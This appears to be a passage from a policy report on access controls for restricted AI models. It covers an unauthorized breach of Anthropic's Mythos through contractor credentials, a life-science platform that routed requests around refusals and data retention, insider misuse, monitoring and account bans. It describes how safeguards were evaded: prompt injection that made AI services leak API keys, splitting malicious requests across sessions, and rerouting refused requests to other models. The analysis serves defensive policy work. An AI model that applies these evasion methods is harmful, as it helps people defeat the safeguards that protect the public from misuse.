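According to SiliconANGLE (2026), unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the users built simple websites and did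 other harmless tasks, and that they also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim that outsiders used the model is fairly credible. The claim that they did nothing harmful is weaker because it came from one unnamed person. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity went further. VKTR noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed at that point how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access. The unauthorized use is therefore well supported by press reporting, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

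If the report is right, checking Anthropic's customers wouldn't have stopped the group, because the contractor already had access through the job. A developer that limits each customer to 25 users also has to count the people at its own vendors who can use the same model.

### Access passed on through a product

A firm that builds a service on an AI model usually sends all its clients' requests through its own account. The model's developer sees the firm's key and may know nothing about the person who typed the request, so Anthropic and OpenAI approve work for clients separately. Anthropic also keeps program access out of the default workspace in its developer console, so a customer has to choose where to turn it on.

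The rule can fail because a dishonest firm ignores it or because an honest one loses control of its service. Anthropic found attackers who planted instructions in text that other companies' AI services processed, causing the services to reveal the API keys they used to reach the underlying models.

The report's clearest example of large-scale sharing comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application mentioned earlier, which presented a military institute's researchers as civilians. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affected how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system.

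Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, including many virologists connected to civilian or military institutions. Claude wasn't available in their countries, so the platform routed their requests through computers in the United States. It also used a service with zero data retention, which hid what they were asking. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

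How much the case proves depends on which part of Anthropic's account one relies on:

- **Observed:** Anthropic describes the platform's routing, its connections to institutions, and the requests it could see. It also found that later research documents emphasized the functions the virus would lose, not those it would gain.
- **Inferred:** From the later documents, Anthropic concluded that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It didn't report seeing the laboratory work.
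- **Not claimed:** Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. It also doesn't say that any of them had approval through a trusted-access program.

Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than the evidence. According to the article, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the situation "incredibly nuanced". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Anthropic also says that naming them could put them in danger. Without the names, outsiders can't check its account.

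In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Opus 5 for about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

Anthropic then looked at 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

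Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't distinguish harmful from beneficial research, and that developers also need trusted-access programs, account information and retained data. The cases support the first claim, but they are weaker evidence that verification would solve the problem, because many of these users were real scientists at real institutions and might have passed a professional check.

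### Approved people who turn to misuse

An approved professional can misuse her access without sharing it with anyone. She doesn't need to defeat the identity check, the hardware key or the network limits, because she is an authorized user.

A good professional record gives only limited reassurance. Anthropic reports that an attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, his bounty record would have looked like evidence of responsible work.

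Laboratories faced the problem of insiders long before AI. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him.

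The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence that connected the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government, reviewed that evidence in 2011 and found it consistent with a link to the flask but not conclusive. The council said that science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, and it didn't judge whether Ivins was guilty.

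If the FBI was right, the attacker was a qualified scientist with legitimate access to anthrax at a government laboratory, so requiring applicants to have expertise and an institutional affiliation would not have excluded him. Even if investigators had proved that the spores came from the flask, they would have needed other evidence to identify the sender, because other people had access to it. Similarly, an AI developer's logs can connect a request to an account but can't prove who was using it.

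One case can't show how common such insiders are. It does show why an institution's approval shouldn't be the last check on its staff.

### OpenAI's insider terms for biology

OpenAI's contract for relaxed biology safeguards on its general-purpose models covers insiders directly. Besides the reporting channels, access reviews and named person mentioned earlier, OpenAI asks about misconduct policies, dividing sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate.

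The 24-hour reporting rule covers unauthorized access and violations of the terms as well as misuse. Under an indemnity clause like the one in the cyber program, the organization must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the organization's credentials in violation of the terms. Government bodies that can't legally accept that clause are exempt.

OpenAI can easily check some of these promises. It can read the misconduct policy, phone the named person, and ask for the date and results of the last access review. If the review removed ten people, OpenAI can see whether their accounts have stopped using the program. It is much harder for OpenAI to tell whether staff trust the reporting channel, whether the reviewer thought about each name, or whether a background check was any good. The published terms let OpenAI demand further documents but don't mention inspections.

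The 24-hour rule is the hardest to check. The 24 hours start only when someone suspects misuse, so they never start for an insider whom nobody suspects. An organization that does suspect misuse also has a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI may suspend its access without a refund and the indemnity could be expensive. OpenAI would probably get more reports if it promised leniency to organizations that report promptly and cooperate.

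### Why approved work is hard to monitor

Developers can look for stolen or shared accounts by comparing each account's current activity with its past activity. For example, the account of a researcher who normally works in English from Boston might suddenly send ten times as many requests, in another language and from another continent. Travel or a new project could explain some of this, but the change gives the developer a reason to ask her about it.

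An insider may misuse access from their usual laptop, at their usual time, with requests that resemble their normal work. For example, a penetration tester could ask the model to write an exploit for a client's login page on Monday and another for her former employer's on Tuesday. Only the client agreed to the test, and the requests may not show that.

A request for a working exploit stands out on a public account but not on a red team's, where such requests are ordinary work. As an invented example, suppose a program has 1,000 approved testers and one of them is misusing it. If the monitoring system flags 30% of the honest testers because their work looks like an attack, reviewers have to clear about 300 innocent people to be confident of finding the one who is misusing the program. If they make the system less sensitive to reduce that workload, they may miss that person.

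People who misuse models also split up their work. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that built malware, but that the safeguards worked less consistently when the group divided the work into smaller tasks across separate sessions. Developers keep logs partly to catch this pattern, even though logging reduces users' privacy.

A list of authorized tests would make monitoring more useful. An approved firm could record which systems it may test and on which dates, and its software could flag requests that name anything else. Many firms couldn't share that list with an AI developer because their clients' names are confidential, but they could check requests against it themselves. An insider could still evade the check by leaving the target's name out of her prompts.

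The employer can often interpret an alert better than the developer can. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Kovacs, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, 2026), the customer's staff can check whether a manager authorized the work. This works poorly if the insider or a friend reads the alerts, so a company should send them to someone outside the team that uses the model.

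### Cutting off access

When a developer suspects misuse, it can return the account to standard safeguards while it investigates. If someone may have stolen the credentials, the developer also has to end open sessions and cancel API keys, because a copied token might otherwise keep working after the owner changes her sign-in method. Investigators can then use the logs and the employer's records to work out who was responsible.

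Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing can be fairer when one employee is at fault, because suspending a whole firm over one tester also takes tools away from up to 74 colleagues, perhaps while they are responding to an attack. But if a developer suspends only the tester and the firm turns out to be a front, her colleagues can continue her work.

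Acting quickly matters because a developer can't take back what the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the development, but the finished platform ran on local models instead of Claude. A saved exploit will also still work after the developer closes the account.

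A ban also has to keep the person from returning. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May, but the platform's operator was back within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Returning to a trusted-access program should be harder, because a banned user would need another person's documents and, for the higher tiers, another organization's credentials. But the platform's users kept reaching Claude without the operator's accounts, through other companies with zero data retention.
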